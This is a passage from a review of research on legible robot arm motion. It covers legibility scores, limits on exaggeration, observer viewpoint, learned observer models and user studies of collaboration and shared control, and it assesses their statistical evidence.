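Unsurprisingly, the score that used people's own guesses as an input did best. Of the others, Wallkotter and colleagues recommend one based on the direction the hand is moving. Dragan and Srinivasa's score is instead based on the cost of reaching each goal.

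The second test used a simulated arm and four cubes. Its 102 participants each saw the first half of two movements from one of three angles. Dragan and Srinivasa's legibility score correlated negatively with people's guesses, because the straighter path scored higher but people found the other one clearer. This is weak evidence against the score, since with only two paths a single wrong ranking is enough to make the correlation negative. People's accuracy also depended on their viewing angle, which does not affect the score.

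### Do people exaggerate when they want to be understood?

If exaggeration shows a goal well, people might use it with each other. In *Communicative Cues for Reach-to-Grasp Motions*, Kebüde, Eteke and colleagues (2018) had 14 people reach for one of two bottles five centimetres apart. In one condition, the experimenter sat opposite and pretended to work on a laptop. In the other, the experimenter watched, and the participants tried to show which bottle they wanted through movement alone, without pointing or using their gaze.

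Few participants exaggerated their movements noticeably, and those who did were mostly reaching for a bottle when one partly blocked the other. The researchers judged this from video, where they could notice a detour of around 15 centimetres but not one of one or two, so they may have missed smaller exaggerations.

People instead took longer, about 750 milliseconds compared with 650, and opened their hand to its widest point earlier, after 59% of the movement compared with 71%. In 103 of 224 comparisons between the two conditions, they also grasped the bottle differently, for example from the top instead of from the side. In an earlier pilot, two of the five participants already knew the research on legible motion, and they swung their arms out much as the planner from that research would.

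Kebüde and colleagues then showed 30 people a simulated robot that used different combinations of these cues. Changing the duration of the movement or the type of grasp helped people guess the target faster and more accurately. Opening the hand earlier made no difference, and exaggeration made people's guesses worse.

This appears to contradict the 2013 result for HERB, but the two studies used different robots and movements, and how much a robot exaggerates may matter a great deal. Still, the result counts against treating a wide swing as the obvious way to show a goal. Kebüde and colleagues also describe earlier work in which a straight movement conveyed the goal better than a curved one.

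The formula favors any motion that makes the true goal seem more probable to the observer, not only a wide swing. The planner produces a swing when the hand's position is the main thing it can vary. Dragan and Srinivasa propose giving the planner several acceptable ways to grasp each object. A robot could then approach from the side when it needs to show its goal and from closer to the front when it only needs to do what people expect.

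## Where the observer model fails

A planner that maximises the legibility score produces motion that is easy to read according to its observer model. Real people can differ from the model. They react differently to a very strange path, they see the robot from one particular place, and they may have expected something other than what the designer wrote into $C$.

### Exaggeration without a limit

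If a small swing to the right makes the goal clearer, the model implies that a larger swing makes it clearer still. Take the scene with the true goal at $(1,4)$ and the other object at $(-1,4)$. Use the squared-velocity cost and allow one second for each trip, so that $V_G(Q)$ is half the squared distance from $Q$ to $G$. When the hand is $x$ units to the right of its starting point, the probability of the true goal is

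$$P = \frac{1}{1+e^{-2x}}.$$

This rises with $x$ and approaches 1. The table shows what happens if the hand passes through $(x,2)$ and covers the whole path in one second at a steady speed.

| Distance to the right at $(x,2)$ | Probability of true goal there | Cost of whole path |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 (direct path) | 0.73 | 8.5 |
| 2 | 0.982 | 12.8 |
| 4 | 0.9997 | 32.6 |
| 8 | 0.9999999 | 120.5 |

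Going from 2 units to 4 adds less than two percentage points and multiplies the path's cost by two and a half. A planner with no limit would still do it, because the score does not include the cost of the whole path. Dragan and Srinivasa prove that with two goals and this cost function, the outward push does not vanish at any finite distance, so the path can become arbitrarily unpredictable.

Long before that, a person would probably have stopped weighing up the two objects and might have decided that the robot was broken or doing something else. The model cannot represent either possibility because its probabilities add up to 1 over the candidate goals. Anything that lowers the probability of the left-hand object therefore raises that of the right-hand one.

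Dragan and Srinivasa's remedy is a ceiling $\beta$ on the expected cost:

$$\max_\xi\ \text{Legibility}[\xi] \quad \text{subject to} \quad C[\xi] \le \beta.$$

They call the paths under this ceiling a *trust region*, because the model can be trusted only there. While the path's cost is below $\beta$, the planner improves the path as before. At the ceiling, the planner removes the part of each step that would raise the cost and corrects any small overshoot. The path can still change shape, but only in ways that don't raise its cost. In the example above, a ceiling of 13 would stop the hand just past two units.

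A designer can't use the score to choose the ceiling, because more exaggeration always raises the score. Dragan and Srinivasa therefore tested seven ceilings on people, using a dot that moved towards one of two goals. The lowest ceiling allowed no exaggeration, so the dot took the predictable path. The others were 10, 20, 40, 80, 160 and 320. The researchers recruited 320 people online and got 297 usable responses. Each person watched one path in a slow, 28-second video, stopped it when they felt sure, and named the goal. The researchers combined speed and accuracy into one score, as in the 2013 study.

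The ceiling accounted for about 20% of the variation in scores. Every path with a ceiling of 20 or more was significantly more legible than the predictable one, and the average score peaked at $\beta = 40$. Dragan and Srinivasa had expected legibility to fall again at high ceilings, but it didn't fall significantly.

The researchers suspected that their measure had missed something, because with the highest ceiling people tended to answer either almost at once or when the dot had nearly arrived. The scores therefore contained little information about the middle of the path. In a follow-up, 90 people watched the first half of the predictable path, the $\beta = 40$ path or the $\beta = 320$ path, which was the widest. They then guessed the goal and rated both their confidence and how strongly they believed that the robot was going for neither object. People who saw the $\beta = 320$ path were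 less confident than those who saw the $\beta = 40$ path, and much more inclined to believe that the robot was going for neither object.

The evidence that a very wide swing does harm comes from the follow-up, which Dragan and Srinivasa designed after the main experiment failed to show it. The main experiment supports a more modest conclusion, that beyond a certain point extra exaggeration makes the motion less efficient without making it more legible. That is still reason enough for a designer not to make the robot swing wider.

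The value 40 applies only to that scene and that cost function. Dragan and Srinivasa suggest that a robot could learn $\beta$ from its user, or allow a higher ceiling when the direct path is more ambiguous. They also think human characters need a lower ceiling than dots, because people have firm expectations about how humans move. They acknowledge that a ceiling only keeps the planner away from paths where the model is known to be poor, and doesn't repair the model.

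### What the observer can see

The score also assumes that the observer always knows exactly where the robot is. Nikolaidis, Dragan and Srinivasa (2016), in *Viewpoint-Based Legibility Optimization*, call such an observer omniscient. Their example is an arm reaching for the right-hand one of two bottles. Someone looking down from above, or sitting across the table, sees the arm swing to the right. Someone sitting beside the robot looks along the direction of the swing and barely notices it. A person using a wheelchair-mounted arm, or an operator watching through the robot's own camera, may have the same difficulty.

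The remedy is to score the path as the observer sees it. The planner converts each point of the path, and each goal, from its position in the room to its position in a flat image seen from the observer's viewpoint. If $T(\xi)$ is the projected path, the planner replaces the cost with

$$\bar{C}[\xi] = C[T(\xi)]$$

and calculates the probabilities and the legibility score as before. The model now assumes that the observer expects an efficient path in the image rather than in the room.

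If the observer sits to the left of the robot and looks slightly downwards, at an angle of 10 degrees, the right-hand bottle is further away from them and so appears higher in their view. Ignoring perspective, moving the hand one unit to the right raises it in the image by only 0.17 units, while lifting it one unit raises it by 0.98, nearly six times as much. Nikolaidis and colleagues' planner therefore exaggerates upwards instead of sideways, without needing a rule about lifting. Its path has the same actual cost as the sideways one, but would be less legible to an omniscient observer.

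When two people watch from different places, the best path for one may be unclear to the other. Even with only one person, the robot has to know where they are.

Nikolaidis and colleagues also consider an arm that passes behind something. While the arm is hidden, the observer knows how much time has passed but not what path the arm is taking. The model assumes the observer imagines the arm continuing efficiently towards each possible goal, and calculates how likely it is to be at each hidden position. The probability of the true goal can still rise, but more slowly than if the observer could see the arm keep exaggerating its motion. When the arm reappears, the probability is the same as if it had been visible all along, because the model uses only the current position.

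A detour hidden behind an obstacle adds nothing to the legibility score, so the planner exaggerates the visible parts of the path and moves more directly in between. This lets it swing wider where someone will see it, for the same total path cost. In large user studies, people found paths planned for their viewpoint, and those planned around hidden stretches, significantly more legible than paths planned for an omniscient observer. *Observer-Aware Legibility for Social Navigation* (Taylor, Mamantov and Admoni) applies a related idea to robot waiters, whose signals are wasted outside a customer's field of view.

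Viewpoint may partly explain why exaggeration made people's guesses worse in the experiment by Kebüde and colleagues. Their participants watched a simulated arm on a flat screen, always from the opposite side of the table, and the arm exaggerated its motion only horizontally. Kebüde and colleagues suggest that the poor sense of depth may have mattered. The exaggeration also came from copying one person's reach rather than from optimising a legibility score.

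In the same study, exaggeration did worse alone than combined with other cues. The score was the fraction of each video people watched before guessing correctly, with a wrong guess counted as the whole video, so lower is better. The average was 0.53 for the plain reach and 0.63 with exaggeration alone. It fell to 0.49 when the arm also changed its grasp, though this improvement on the plain reach was not significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The best average, 0.44, came from using all four cues together, including exaggeration. A swing that misleads people on its own may be harmless, or even useful, when something else about the movement already indicates the goal.

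A robot can also learn to adapt to a viewpoint. In *A Robot Learning System for Viewpoint-aware Legible Motion Planning*, Nguyen, Chiu and colleagues trained policies that receive the positions of the goal and a distracting object, the robot's state, and whether the observer is watching from above or from the side. They trained one policy by imitation, using 60 demonstrations from a single operator who tried to move legibly for each view. They trained another by *reinforcement learning*, in which a policy learns by trial and error to earn more reward. The reward encouraged the arm to reach the goal and penalised it for coming too close to the distracting object, with both distances measured in the observer's two-dimensional view.

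The arm learned to rise over the distracting object when the observer was at the side, and to go around it at table height when the observer was above. Ten people watched videos of the motion and paused them when they felt sure of the target. The imitation policy scored about as well as the operator's demonstrations, and the reinforcement learning policy scored about 15% higher.

Nguyen and colleagues then showed people motion intended for the other viewpoint. From above, an arm that was rising over the distracting object seemed to be heading straight for it. The average score was only 0.281, where 1 would mean a correct answer at the very start. These figures are rough, with ten raters and two videos per policy, but the geometry predicts the drop. Training a policy on legible demonstrations without recording where the observer was therefore risks producing motion that misleads people. *Legible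 Robot Pointing* (Holladay, Dragan and Srinivasa, 2014) found a less severe dependence on viewpoint for pointing gestures. Optimising the gesture never made it less clear, but the benefit varied with the viewpoint.

### Straight paths that people read well

Even with viewpoint corrected, $C$ may not describe what people expect. HERB's observers disagreed about how the robot would reach for a bottle, and other studies suggest that exaggeration isn't always the clearest signal.

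Zhao, Shome and colleagues tested this in *An Experimental Study for Identifying Features of Legible Manipulator Paths*, using a physical two-armed Baxter robot and a row of 15 cups, ten of which served as targets. Thirty people sat near the robot and turned a pointer towards the cup they thought it was reaching for. Each watched 150 reaches, all slowed to eight seconds. The researchers recorded when the pointer settled on the right cup.

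They compared five kinds of path:

- a straight path with the hand pointing at the target
- a curved, exaggerated path with the hand pointing at the target
- a straight path with the hand pointing down
- a path that went over the target with the hand pointing down, as in factory work
- the path that changed the joint angles least

People generally identified the target soonest on the straight path with the pointing hand, and next soonest on the curved one. The path that changed the joint angles least was usually the hardest to read, especially early in the reach. People got better at reading it with practice, but it never became as clear as the others.

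Zhao and colleagues were surprised that the curve did worse than the straight line. They suggest that the crowded table was responsible, because an arm that swings away from one cup swings towards another. This fits the model's prediction that exaggeration can't help a robot reaching for the middle object in a row. However, the difference between the two pointing paths was not statistically significant in any of their comparisons. There is better evidence that the hand's direction matters, since on straight paths people settled on the right cup significantly sooner when the hand pointed at the target than when it pointed down.

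A score based only on the hand's position would miss this cue. In principle, $C$ can include the hand's orientation, but the usual squared-velocity cost for a moving point does not. According to *Through the Clutter* (2024), most earlier work on legible arm motion tested its solutions only in uncluttered scenes rather than crowded ones like this.

The robot's appearance matters too. *Evaluating intent-expressive robot arm motion* (Bodden, Rakita and colleagues, 2016) compared several ways of generating motion in a series of experiments with people. The best method depended on the design of the arm and the measure of success, among other things. Kebüde and colleagues summarise the result as showing that simple and straight motions can express intent as well as exaggerated ones, depending on how human-like the robot is. A planner tuned on one arm may therefore need retuning for another, even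 if both could follow the same path.

### Comparing the scores with each other

If no one kind of motion is always clearest, researchers need an efficient way to compare legibility scores. Wallkotter and colleagues checked ten scores on the same handmade paths, which avoided the 45 separate experiments needed to test them in pairs.

People's guesses about those paths showed that a designer's intuition can be unreliable. People misread the deliberately confusing path at first, as intended, but they also misread one that was not meant to confuse. On another path, they guessed worse after seeing half of the movement than after seeing a quarter, a drop that a single score for the whole path would hide.

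Most of the scores ranked the movements in similar ways, but in the test with the physical arm, Dragan and Srinivasa's score had only a low or medium correlation with the others. It still matched people's guesses in that test about as well as most of them did, so the difference doesn't make it wrong. It may measure something that the others don't. Wallkotter and colleagues point out that researchers often design new scores to differ from this one, which would also weaken the correlation.

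Nikolaidis and colleagues' score was the only one that explicitly took the viewing angle into account, but in the test with three angles it matched people's guesses less well than the other scores that correlated positively with them. It applies Dragan and Srinivasa's formula, which had wrongly favoured the straighter of the two paths, to the projected path. Projection accounts for what the observer can see but leaves the formula's assumptions about how they interpret it unchanged.

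Wallkotter and colleagues recommend a score that compares the hand's direction of motion with the direction of the goal. A hand heading straight for its target scores well, which fits Zhao and colleagues' results better than a preference for wide swings would. But the recommendation is based on ten handmade paths across the two tests, and Wallkotter and colleagues used each score more or less as published, without tuning it to their scenes.

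### Learning the observer model from examples

Most of the published scores matched people's guesses only moderately well, so the scores probably leave out something that people use. One response is to learn the observer model instead of writing it by hand. In *SLOT-V*, Wallkötter, Chetouani and Castellano (2022) propose learning it from paths labelled with the goals that people infer from them. Researchers already collect these guesses when they test a planner. If 70% of viewers think an arm is reaching for the red cube and 30% for the blue one, those percentages are the label.

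SLOT-V uses a neural network $u_\theta(q,G)$ that takes a position $q$ and a goal $G$ and outputs a number for how strongly being there suggests that goal. Here $\theta$ stands for the network's adjustable parameters. Adding up the outputs along a path gives a total $s_G$ for each goal, and the totals become probabilities:

$$s_G = \int u_\theta(\xi(t),G)\,dt, \qquad P(G\mid\xi) = \frac{\exp(s_G)}{\sum_{G'}\exp(s_{G'})}.$$

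Training adjusts $\theta$ until these probabilities are close to the labels. A planner can then use the trained model in place of a handwritten one.

Two design choices help the model work in new scenes. The network receives the hand's position relative to the goal, so it doesn't have to relearn the same relationship for every part of the table. It also scores each goal separately, so the number of objects can change.

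This simple network takes only hand positions as input and adds up its outputs, so the order in which the hand visited those positions doesn't affect the result. It also has no input for the direction the hand was pointing, which was the most useful cue in Zhao and colleagues' experiment. A version for real observers would probably need more inputs.

To test SLOT-V, Wallkötter and colleagues generated 100,000 random paths for a simulated arm, in 250 scenes with two, three, five or six cubes. They labelled the paths with four existing formulas, including those of Dragan and Srinivasa and of Nikolaidis and colleagues, and trained a separate model on each set of labels. On new paths, including ones in scenes with cubes in new positions or with four or eight cubes, the models' accuracy ranged from about 88% to almost 100%. T-REX, an alternative method that learns from rankings of paths, reached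 75% to 88%.

The experiment shows that one network design can imitate several handwritten models. Because none of the labels came from people, it doesn't show that the network can predict a human observer better than those models do, and a perfect imitation would also reproduce their mistakes.

SLOT-V needed about 10,000 different examples to reach 80% accuracy, which Wallkötter and colleagues say is too many for people to label. With 80 people guessing per path, as in the test with the physical arm, 10,000 paths would require 800,000 guesses, although one person could label many paths and fewer guesses per path might be enough.

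The score based directly on people's guesses avoids this problem because people give feedback while the robot moves. Wallkotter and colleagues don't recommend it for general use, since every evaluation needs a person, but they think it could suit a robot that updates its model after each interaction with a user.

One compromise would be to keep a handwritten formula and learn only a few of its parameters, such as how much an extra centimetre counts against a goal. Wallkötter and colleagues suggest something similar for cases where safety matters, because designers can analyse an explicit formula more easily than a neural network. The robot would need far fewer examples, but it could only learn the kinds of expectation that the formula already allows for. For example, a robot that could only adjust a path-length penalty could not learn that people look at where the hand is pointing.

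## Coordination and preference when people work beside a robot arm

Most of the experiments so far asked people to watch a robot and name its goal. Someone working with a robot also has their own job to do, and guessing the robot's goal early is only useful if it helps with that job. Dragan and colleagues tested whether it helps in an experiment where people filled tea orders with a robot. The 18 volunteers came from the local community, and only five had a technical background.

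Each volunteer filled four orders with each of the three kinds of motion. The researchers described the kinds as different robot "programs", so that volunteers wouldn't look for differences in movement, and varied the sequence of programs between volunteers. Everyone first did a practice round in which the robot moved predictably, so they learned to expect direct reaches. The robot always took the two front cups before the two back ones. Once it had taken one cup of a pair, the volunteer knew which came next, so they only had to guess in the first and third orders.

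All the trajectories lasted equally long, so the legible arm moved faster to cover its longer path. This isolates the effect of the path's shape, but it also hides the extra time that a robot already at its speed limit would need for the detour.

The functional planner samples randomly and produces a different path each time, so the researchers generated several paths and used the one with the lowest legibility score. They wanted to capture cases where such a planner misleads people by accident. This made the functional robot close to a worst case, so comparing legible with predictable motion gives better evidence of the value of legibility than comparing legible with functional motion.

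### Starting sooner and finishing sooner

*Coordination time* is the time from the start of the robot's movement until the person has correctly inferred its goal. Volunteers showed they had inferred it by calling out the colour or reaching for the right ingredients. In the ambiguous third order, legible motion cut coordination time by 33% compared with predictable motion ($p = .01$), and 17 of the 18 volunteers were faster with legible motion. Coordination took much longer with functional motion than with either of the others. In the first order, where the cups stood well apart, legible and predictable motion did equally well, as the observer model would suggest.

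The benefit was less clear for total task time, which ran until the last ingredient touched the tray. The difference between legible and predictable motion was not statistically significant ($p = .27$). Video recordings showed that some volunteers worked out the right cup early but then lost some of the time they had gained by hesitating and looking back at the robot to check.

That p-value may be too high, and the time saving was probably real but small. Fifteen of the 18 volunteers finished sooner with legible motion, and if the motion made no difference, a split at least that lopsided would come up less than 1% of the time. The published test's degrees of freedom match those of a test that treats the 54 measurements as coming from 54 different people. Such a test doesn't account for some people being quicker than others, so it is less able to detect a small saving.

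Even so, the time saved would not have got the tea made any earlier. The robot took longer over its part of each order than the volunteers took over theirs, so a volunteer who finished sooner just waited longer. The time saved would matter more with a faster robot, or if the person had something else to do.

With functional motion, most people kept working while the arm moved erratically, although the researchers had expected them to wait for it to stop. Some leaned away or carried their ingredients to the tray by a curved route. Participants complained mainly that the arm was hard to coordinate with, rather than that it felt dangerous. One volunteer called out "Wait for me!" while hurrying to catch up after a long wait to identify the cup.

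Chang, Gutierrez and colleagues (2018) later ran a similar test, reported in *Effects of Integrated Intent Recognition and Communication on Human-Robot Collaboration*. They had 18 students empty cups into bins with a robot. The student picked up a cup, the robot took one from the other side, and both had to pour into the same bin. The robot chose the bin, so the student had to infer it from the arm's movement. The researchers varied whether the arm moved legibly or predictably, and whether the robot recognised the student's choice of cup from their hand movement or only after they had picked the cup up.

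Students started moving towards the right bin somewhat sooner when the arm moved legibly, but the difference was not statistically significant ($p < .09$). Many of them timed their pouring to coincide with the robot's instead of trying to be quick, apparently because that felt like working together. Measuring speed may therefore miss part of what people gain from knowing a robot's goal.

### Which robot people preferred

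At the end of the tea experiment, volunteers said which program they had been fastest with, which was easiest and which they preferred. Twelve of the 18 preferred the legible one. The researchers combined the three answers into a single score. Legible motion scored significantly better than predictable motion ($p < .01$), which scored only marginally better than functional motion ($p = .08$).

This is evidence of a preference, though two of the three questions were about speed and ease. On the preference question alone, one volunteer chose the functional program and five chose the predictable one. A split at least as uneven as twelve to five would occur by chance about one time in seven. People's answers to the three questions agreed closely, so they seem to have preferred whichever robot was easiest to work with.

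Volunteers also rated each program on seven-point scales for qualities such as fluency, trust, safety and the robot's contribution to the team. Functional motion scored significantly lower than predictable and legible motion on every scale. Legible motion tended to score higher than predictable motion, with the largest difference in fluency, but none of these differences was significant. The two had the same safety ratings.

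There are two likely reasons why the scales didn't separate legible motion from predictable motion. One is that both scored near the top of the scale. Asked whether it was easy to predict what the robot was reaching for, volunteers gave predictable motion an average of 6 out of 7 and legible motion 6.61. The other is that both would have looked good next to the functional robot, whose arm twisted about and seemed to go for the wrong cup.

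Chang and colleagues' results fit the second explanation. Their study used many of the same questions but had no functional robot, and student participants rated legible motion significantly higher than predictable motion for fluency, contribution and capability. This reverses the pattern in the tea experiment, where the clear difference was in speed. The tasks also differed in other ways, so the lack of a functional robot may not fully explain the reversal.

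Fourteen of the 18 students thought that one of the four programs had performed significantly better than the rest. Going by the published percentages, eleven of them named a program with legible motion, and seven of those eleven named the one that also recognised their intentions early. These answers suggest a preference for legible motion, though judging that a program performed better is not quite the same as preferring it.

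People liked the legible robot because they could tell what its goal was, and few seem to have liked it for being considerate. In the tea experiment, volunteers rated whether the robot could reason about how to make its goal easier to predict, and the average ratings were almost the same, at 5.27 for legible motion and 5.11 for predictable motion. Some volunteers did notice that the wide movements helped, and one compared the start of the reach to pointing.

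Participants attributed more personality to the functional robot than to the other two. They described it as searching, playing or tricking them, and one thought it had "its own agenda". A couple of people rated it the most intelligent of the three, even though its odd movements came from random sampling.

Preferences may also vary with personality. Extroverted volunteers were less likely to prefer legible motion ($r = -.49$, $p = .04$), although it helped them coordinate just as much. Dragan and colleagues have no explanation and ask for more research. The questionnaire measured five personality traits in only 18 people, so one correlation of this size could easily be a coincidence.

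### Easy motion came to seem expected

Volunteers tended to rate the legible robot higher than the predictable one, both on how easy it was to read and on how closely it matched what they expected. The researchers had predicted that the predictable robot would score higher only on the second. Legibility and predictability scores correlated at .91 across all the ratings.

People's descriptions followed the same pattern. Some called the legible reach "natural", "direct" or "efficient", although it took a detour. Some described the direct reach as inefficient, or as starting out towards the other cup, which it didn't. Dragan and colleagues conclude that because the legible motion was easy to work with, people *rationalised* it, coming to believe that it was what they would have expected.

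The correlation between the two scales is weaker evidence that people don't distinguish legible from predictable motion than it looks. A third of the ratings were for functional motion, which people rated low on both scales. That alone would produce a strong correlation, even if people could tell the other two apart. The better evidence is that legible motion scored at least as high as predictable motion on a scale designed to favour predictable motion.

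The online follow-up tested this explanation with 16 people. Like the volunteers, they had seen a reach from the practice round, but they did not have to make tea or guess the cup. With no goal to infer, they chose HERB's direct reach, the predictable motion under the model, about 70% of the time.

In her thesis, Dragan limits this result to people who have already seen the robot reach directly. The online viewers in the 2013 study had not, and they found HERB's wide swing at least as expected as its direct reach. Practice with the robot seems to have led people to expect a direct reach, and the need to coordinate then seems to have overridden that expectation.

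The follow-up can't establish this on its own, because it changed more than the need to guess. Its participants watched videos instead of standing beside the robot, chose between two reaches instead of rating each one, and never saw the functional arm. They also considered what they expected before seeing the motion, whereas the volunteers had to reconstruct their expectations afterwards. Hindsight or a general liking for the easier program could have produced similar ratings.

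People who have just worked with a robot and people who have only watched it can disagree about which movement they expected. A robot trained on rankings of video clips may therefore not move as the people working beside it expect. The disagreement also makes questionnaires a poor measure of predictability during shared work. Asking people beforehand to draw or choose the path they expect is closer to the definition of predictability.

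### When the robot's goal matters less

The researchers designed the tea task so that the volunteer depended on reading the robot's motion, while the robot never had to react to the volunteer. Dragan describes the study as narrow and the task as contrived. In many shared workspaces, people can do most of their work without knowing what the robot will pick up next.

In *The Effects of Robot Motion on Comfort Dynamics of Novice Users*, Howell, Kolb and colleagues (2023) studied 40 students who had never worked with a physical robot. Each student sat across a table from a robot arm. In each of 12 rounds, the student screwed a nut onto a bolt at a position shown on a screen while the robot took away a block. Students didn't know which block the robot would take, but they could do their own task without knowing. They then rated their comfort from 0 to 10.

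The researchers varied three things:

- whether the robot's target lay inside or outside the area where the student's hands were working
- whether the hand moved at about 10 or 19 centimetres per second
- whether it went straight to the block or took a legible route, lining up with the block's column first and then moving along it

Students were considerably more comfortable when the robot stayed out of the area they were using ($p = .0001$), and their comfort varied less from round to round. Neither the robot's speed ($p = .99$) nor the legibility of its motion ($p = .57$) had a significant effect on comfort. A separate questionnaire about discomfort at the end gave the same result.

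This agrees with the tea experiment, where legible and predictable motion felt equally safe. Knowing which block an arm will pick up doesn't help much if the arm has to pass close to your hands to get it. Legibility might matter more for comfort when a person and a robot have to get past each other, as in the hallway study *Intent Representation and Human Distraction Modulate the Effects of Legible Robot Motion* (2026).

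The null result for legibility has limits, though. Each student experienced only one of the eight combinations, so the study compared 20 people who saw legible motion with 20 who didn't, and a study of that size can reliably detect only a large effect. Howell and colleagues designed the legible routes by hand, assuming people would notice the grid on the table. They didn't optimise a legibility score or check whether students recognised the target sooner.

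Legibility did affect how people worked. The researchers used video to measure how long students stood idle when they could have been moving. In the early rounds, students stood idle considerably longer when the legible arm was slow than when it was fast. Speed made little difference when the arm took straight paths. Howell and colleagues suspect that a slow arm on an indirect route looked confusing, so newcomers paused to work out what it was doing.

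A simpler possibility is that cautious newcomers were waiting for the arm to leave. The legible route was longer, and at half the speed the arm spent more time over the table. Either way, a detour that helps a tea-maker start sooner can cause someone else, who doesn't need to know the arm's goal, to stop.

Legible motion also did little to help people supervising a robot. In *Effects of Robot Competency and Motion Legibility on Human Correction Feedback*, Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025) asked 60 people to watch an arm place coloured shapes into holes and to push it towards the right hole when they thought it would fail. Legibility did not significantly affect how accurately they predicted success or failure. With predictable and legible motion, the people who stepped in did so when only 4% to 16% of the path remained on average, and by then the goal is clear from almost any path. The sample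 was also small, with ten people per condition, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

In other tasks, people also need to know the robot's goal, but it is harder to show. The ambiguous tea order involved only two cups, but a real counter may hold dozens of objects. In *Through the Clutter*, 40 people watched a Baxter robot reach for an object in stages and guessed the target after each stage. Their guesses were significantly further from the target when 20 objects were jumbled together than when five were in a row. This was true of both legible planners in the study, though one worked better in clutter than the other.

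Some decline is inevitable when there are more objects to choose from. The study didn't include a plain direct reach, so it can't show whether clutter reduces the advantage of legible motion or just makes the task harder however the arm moves. Participants also disagreed about what would help. Many asked for smoother movement, and many of those wanted straight lines. Some wanted the arm to move more directly towards the object instead of hovering above the table first, although the planner included the hovering to make the arm's goal clearer.

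The study was also shorter than real work, with each volunteer filling only four orders per program. Dragan expects that over weeks of shared work people would get used to a robot and need legible motion less. She doesn't expect the need to disappear, because people still exaggerate their movements when they work together, even though they know very well how other people move. Kebüde and colleagues saw little such exaggeration among people reaching for bottles, but even a familiar direct reach is ambiguous when two cups stand side by side.

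### Showing users which goal the robot has inferred

So far, the person has had to guess the robot's goal. In *shared control*, also called shared autonomy, the robot instead guesses which object a person wants as they steer the arm with a joystick, and helps them reach it. Researchers develop such systems mainly for people with motor impairments, who may find it tiring to steer an arm all the way.

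If a tissue and a cup lie in nearly the same direction, a robot that helps by the shortest route doesn't reveal which one it has inferred as the goal. The user can't tell whether it is safe to let go of the joystick, so they keep steering. If the robot has inferred the wrong goal, they find out late. *Legible Shared Autonomy* (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2026) addresses this by making the robot's help legible. The user already knows the goal but needs to learn from the motion whether the robot has identified it correctly.

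The robot starts with a model of how people steer. A push on the joystick is more likely the more progress it makes towards the person's goal, and less likely the more effort it takes. Each push updates the probability of every candidate goal. Let $\hat G$ be the most probable one, and let $\pi(a \mid G)$ be the probability that a person heading for $G$ would make the movement $a$. The legibility of a movement by the robot is then

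$$L(a) = \log \pi(a \mid \hat G) - \log \max_{G \ne \hat G} \pi(a \mid G).$$

This score compares how well the movement fits the inferred goal with how well it fits the most easily confused alternative. A score near zero means the movement fits both goals about equally well, and a negative score means it fits the alternative better.

With two goals, the effort term cancels because it is the same whichever goal the person has. Apart from a constant, the formula then reduces to the movement's progress towards one goal minus its progress towards the other. Dragan and Srinivasa's model compares goals in the same way, but their planner optimises a whole trajectory in advance. In shared control, the user's next movement is unknown, so Liu and colleagues score one small movement at a time.

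At each moment, the robot considers a range of directions and picks the movement that maximises

$$\lambda L(a) - d(a),$$

where $d(a)$ is the distance to the inferred goal that would remain afterwards. With $\lambda = 0$, the robot heads straight for the goal, as in ordinary shared control. Larger values produce more exaggeration.

The arm then carries out a weighted mixture of the user's command and the robot's. The user's weight starts at 0.6 and falls towards 0.2 as the robot's confidence rises above 60% and the goal gets nearer. In the simulated version of the task, a robot that was 80% confident and 450 pixels from the goal would give the user a weight of 0.5. If the user lets go of the joystick, the robot takes over completely. The robot therefore has the most influence late in the reach, whereas Dragan and Srinivasa's score gives the most credit for early information.

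Liu and colleagues first tested this on a screen. Twenty people used a game controller to steer a dot towards one of two goals about two degrees apart as seen from the starting point. The program paused halfway through each of 15 trials, and participants answered whether the robot had understood their intention and which goal it had inferred. They later rated each setting from 1 to 10.

| Measure | No legibility ($\lambda = 0$) | Medium ($\lambda = 5$) | High ($\lambda = 10$) |
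|---|---|---|---|
| Trials where people felt understood | 38% | 96% | 99% |
| Trials where people named the inferred goal correctly | 54% | 96% | 99% |
| How intuitive the robot was | 3.90 | 6.70 | 8.35 |
| How well they collaborated | 4.25 | 7.00 | 6.95 |

Without legibility, people named the goal the robot had inferred only slightly more often than they would have by guessing. This is to be expected, because a direct path to either goal looks almost identical at that point. The second row is the better measure of what the motion conveyed, because the first counts everyone who answered "yes", whether or not the robot had understood them.

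The highest setting made the robot seem more intuitive than the medium one but didn't improve collaboration. Some participants found it too assertive and preferred the medium setting, though it was slightly less clear. As with the ceiling on exaggeration, the first increases brought most of the benefit, and further increases gave people more exaggeration than they wanted.

The second test used a physical arm with six joints. Fifteen people steered it towards one of two small boxes eight centimetres apart, five times with ordinary shared control and five times with legible help ($\lambda = 1$). With legible help, their average rating for how intuitive the robot was rose from 5.08 to 8.25 out of 10, and their rating for collaboration rose from 5.28 to 8.17. These differences are much larger than those in the tea experiment. The baseline again matters, because both tests used goals that could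 barely be told apart with direct help.

People also steered less with legible help. Control effort, the average strength of their joystick input, fell 27%, from 19.96 to 14.50 ($p = .004$). But the average reach took 12% longer, 11.13 seconds instead of 9.91. The test statistic for duration was zero, which means none of the 15 people was faster with legible help.

Because control effort is an average over time, a longer reach offsets part of the reduction. Multiplying the averages by the durations suggests that the total input per reach fell by roughly 18%. For someone who finds steering tiring, that is still worth about an extra second. The tea experiment could not measure this added time because it gave every trajectory the same duration.

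Ratings of intuitiveness and collaboration correlated at .93, and Liu and colleagues conclude that feeling understood is the main thing that makes collaboration good. As with the .91 in the tea experiment, much of this correlation comes from pooling a condition that scored low on both scales with one that scored high on both. The data would also look the same if people gave similar answers to two similar questions.

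It is also unclear whether the benefit extends to other users and settings. Liu and colleagues don't describe any of their participants as having a motor impairment, and people with such impairments may weigh effort against time differently from people who can steer easily. Both experiments had only two targets, so they didn't test whether the benefit holds on a crowded table.

The most important open question is what happens when the robot is confident about the wrong object. Legible help should let the user see the mistake sooner, because the arm visibly heads for that object. But the robot also takes more control as its confidence grows. With the user's weight at 0.2, the robot's command counts four times as much as the user's, so the user would have to push hard to correct the mistake. Pushing the other way should lower the robot's confidence and return some control to the user, but neither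 experiment measured how quickly that happens.

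## Legible motion when people and robots pass each other

In most experiments so far, people needed to know which object a robot arm was reaching for. Someone who meets a robot in a corridor needs to know on which side it will pass, early enough to leave that side free. Whether it will stop at the lift or the printer hardly matters to them.

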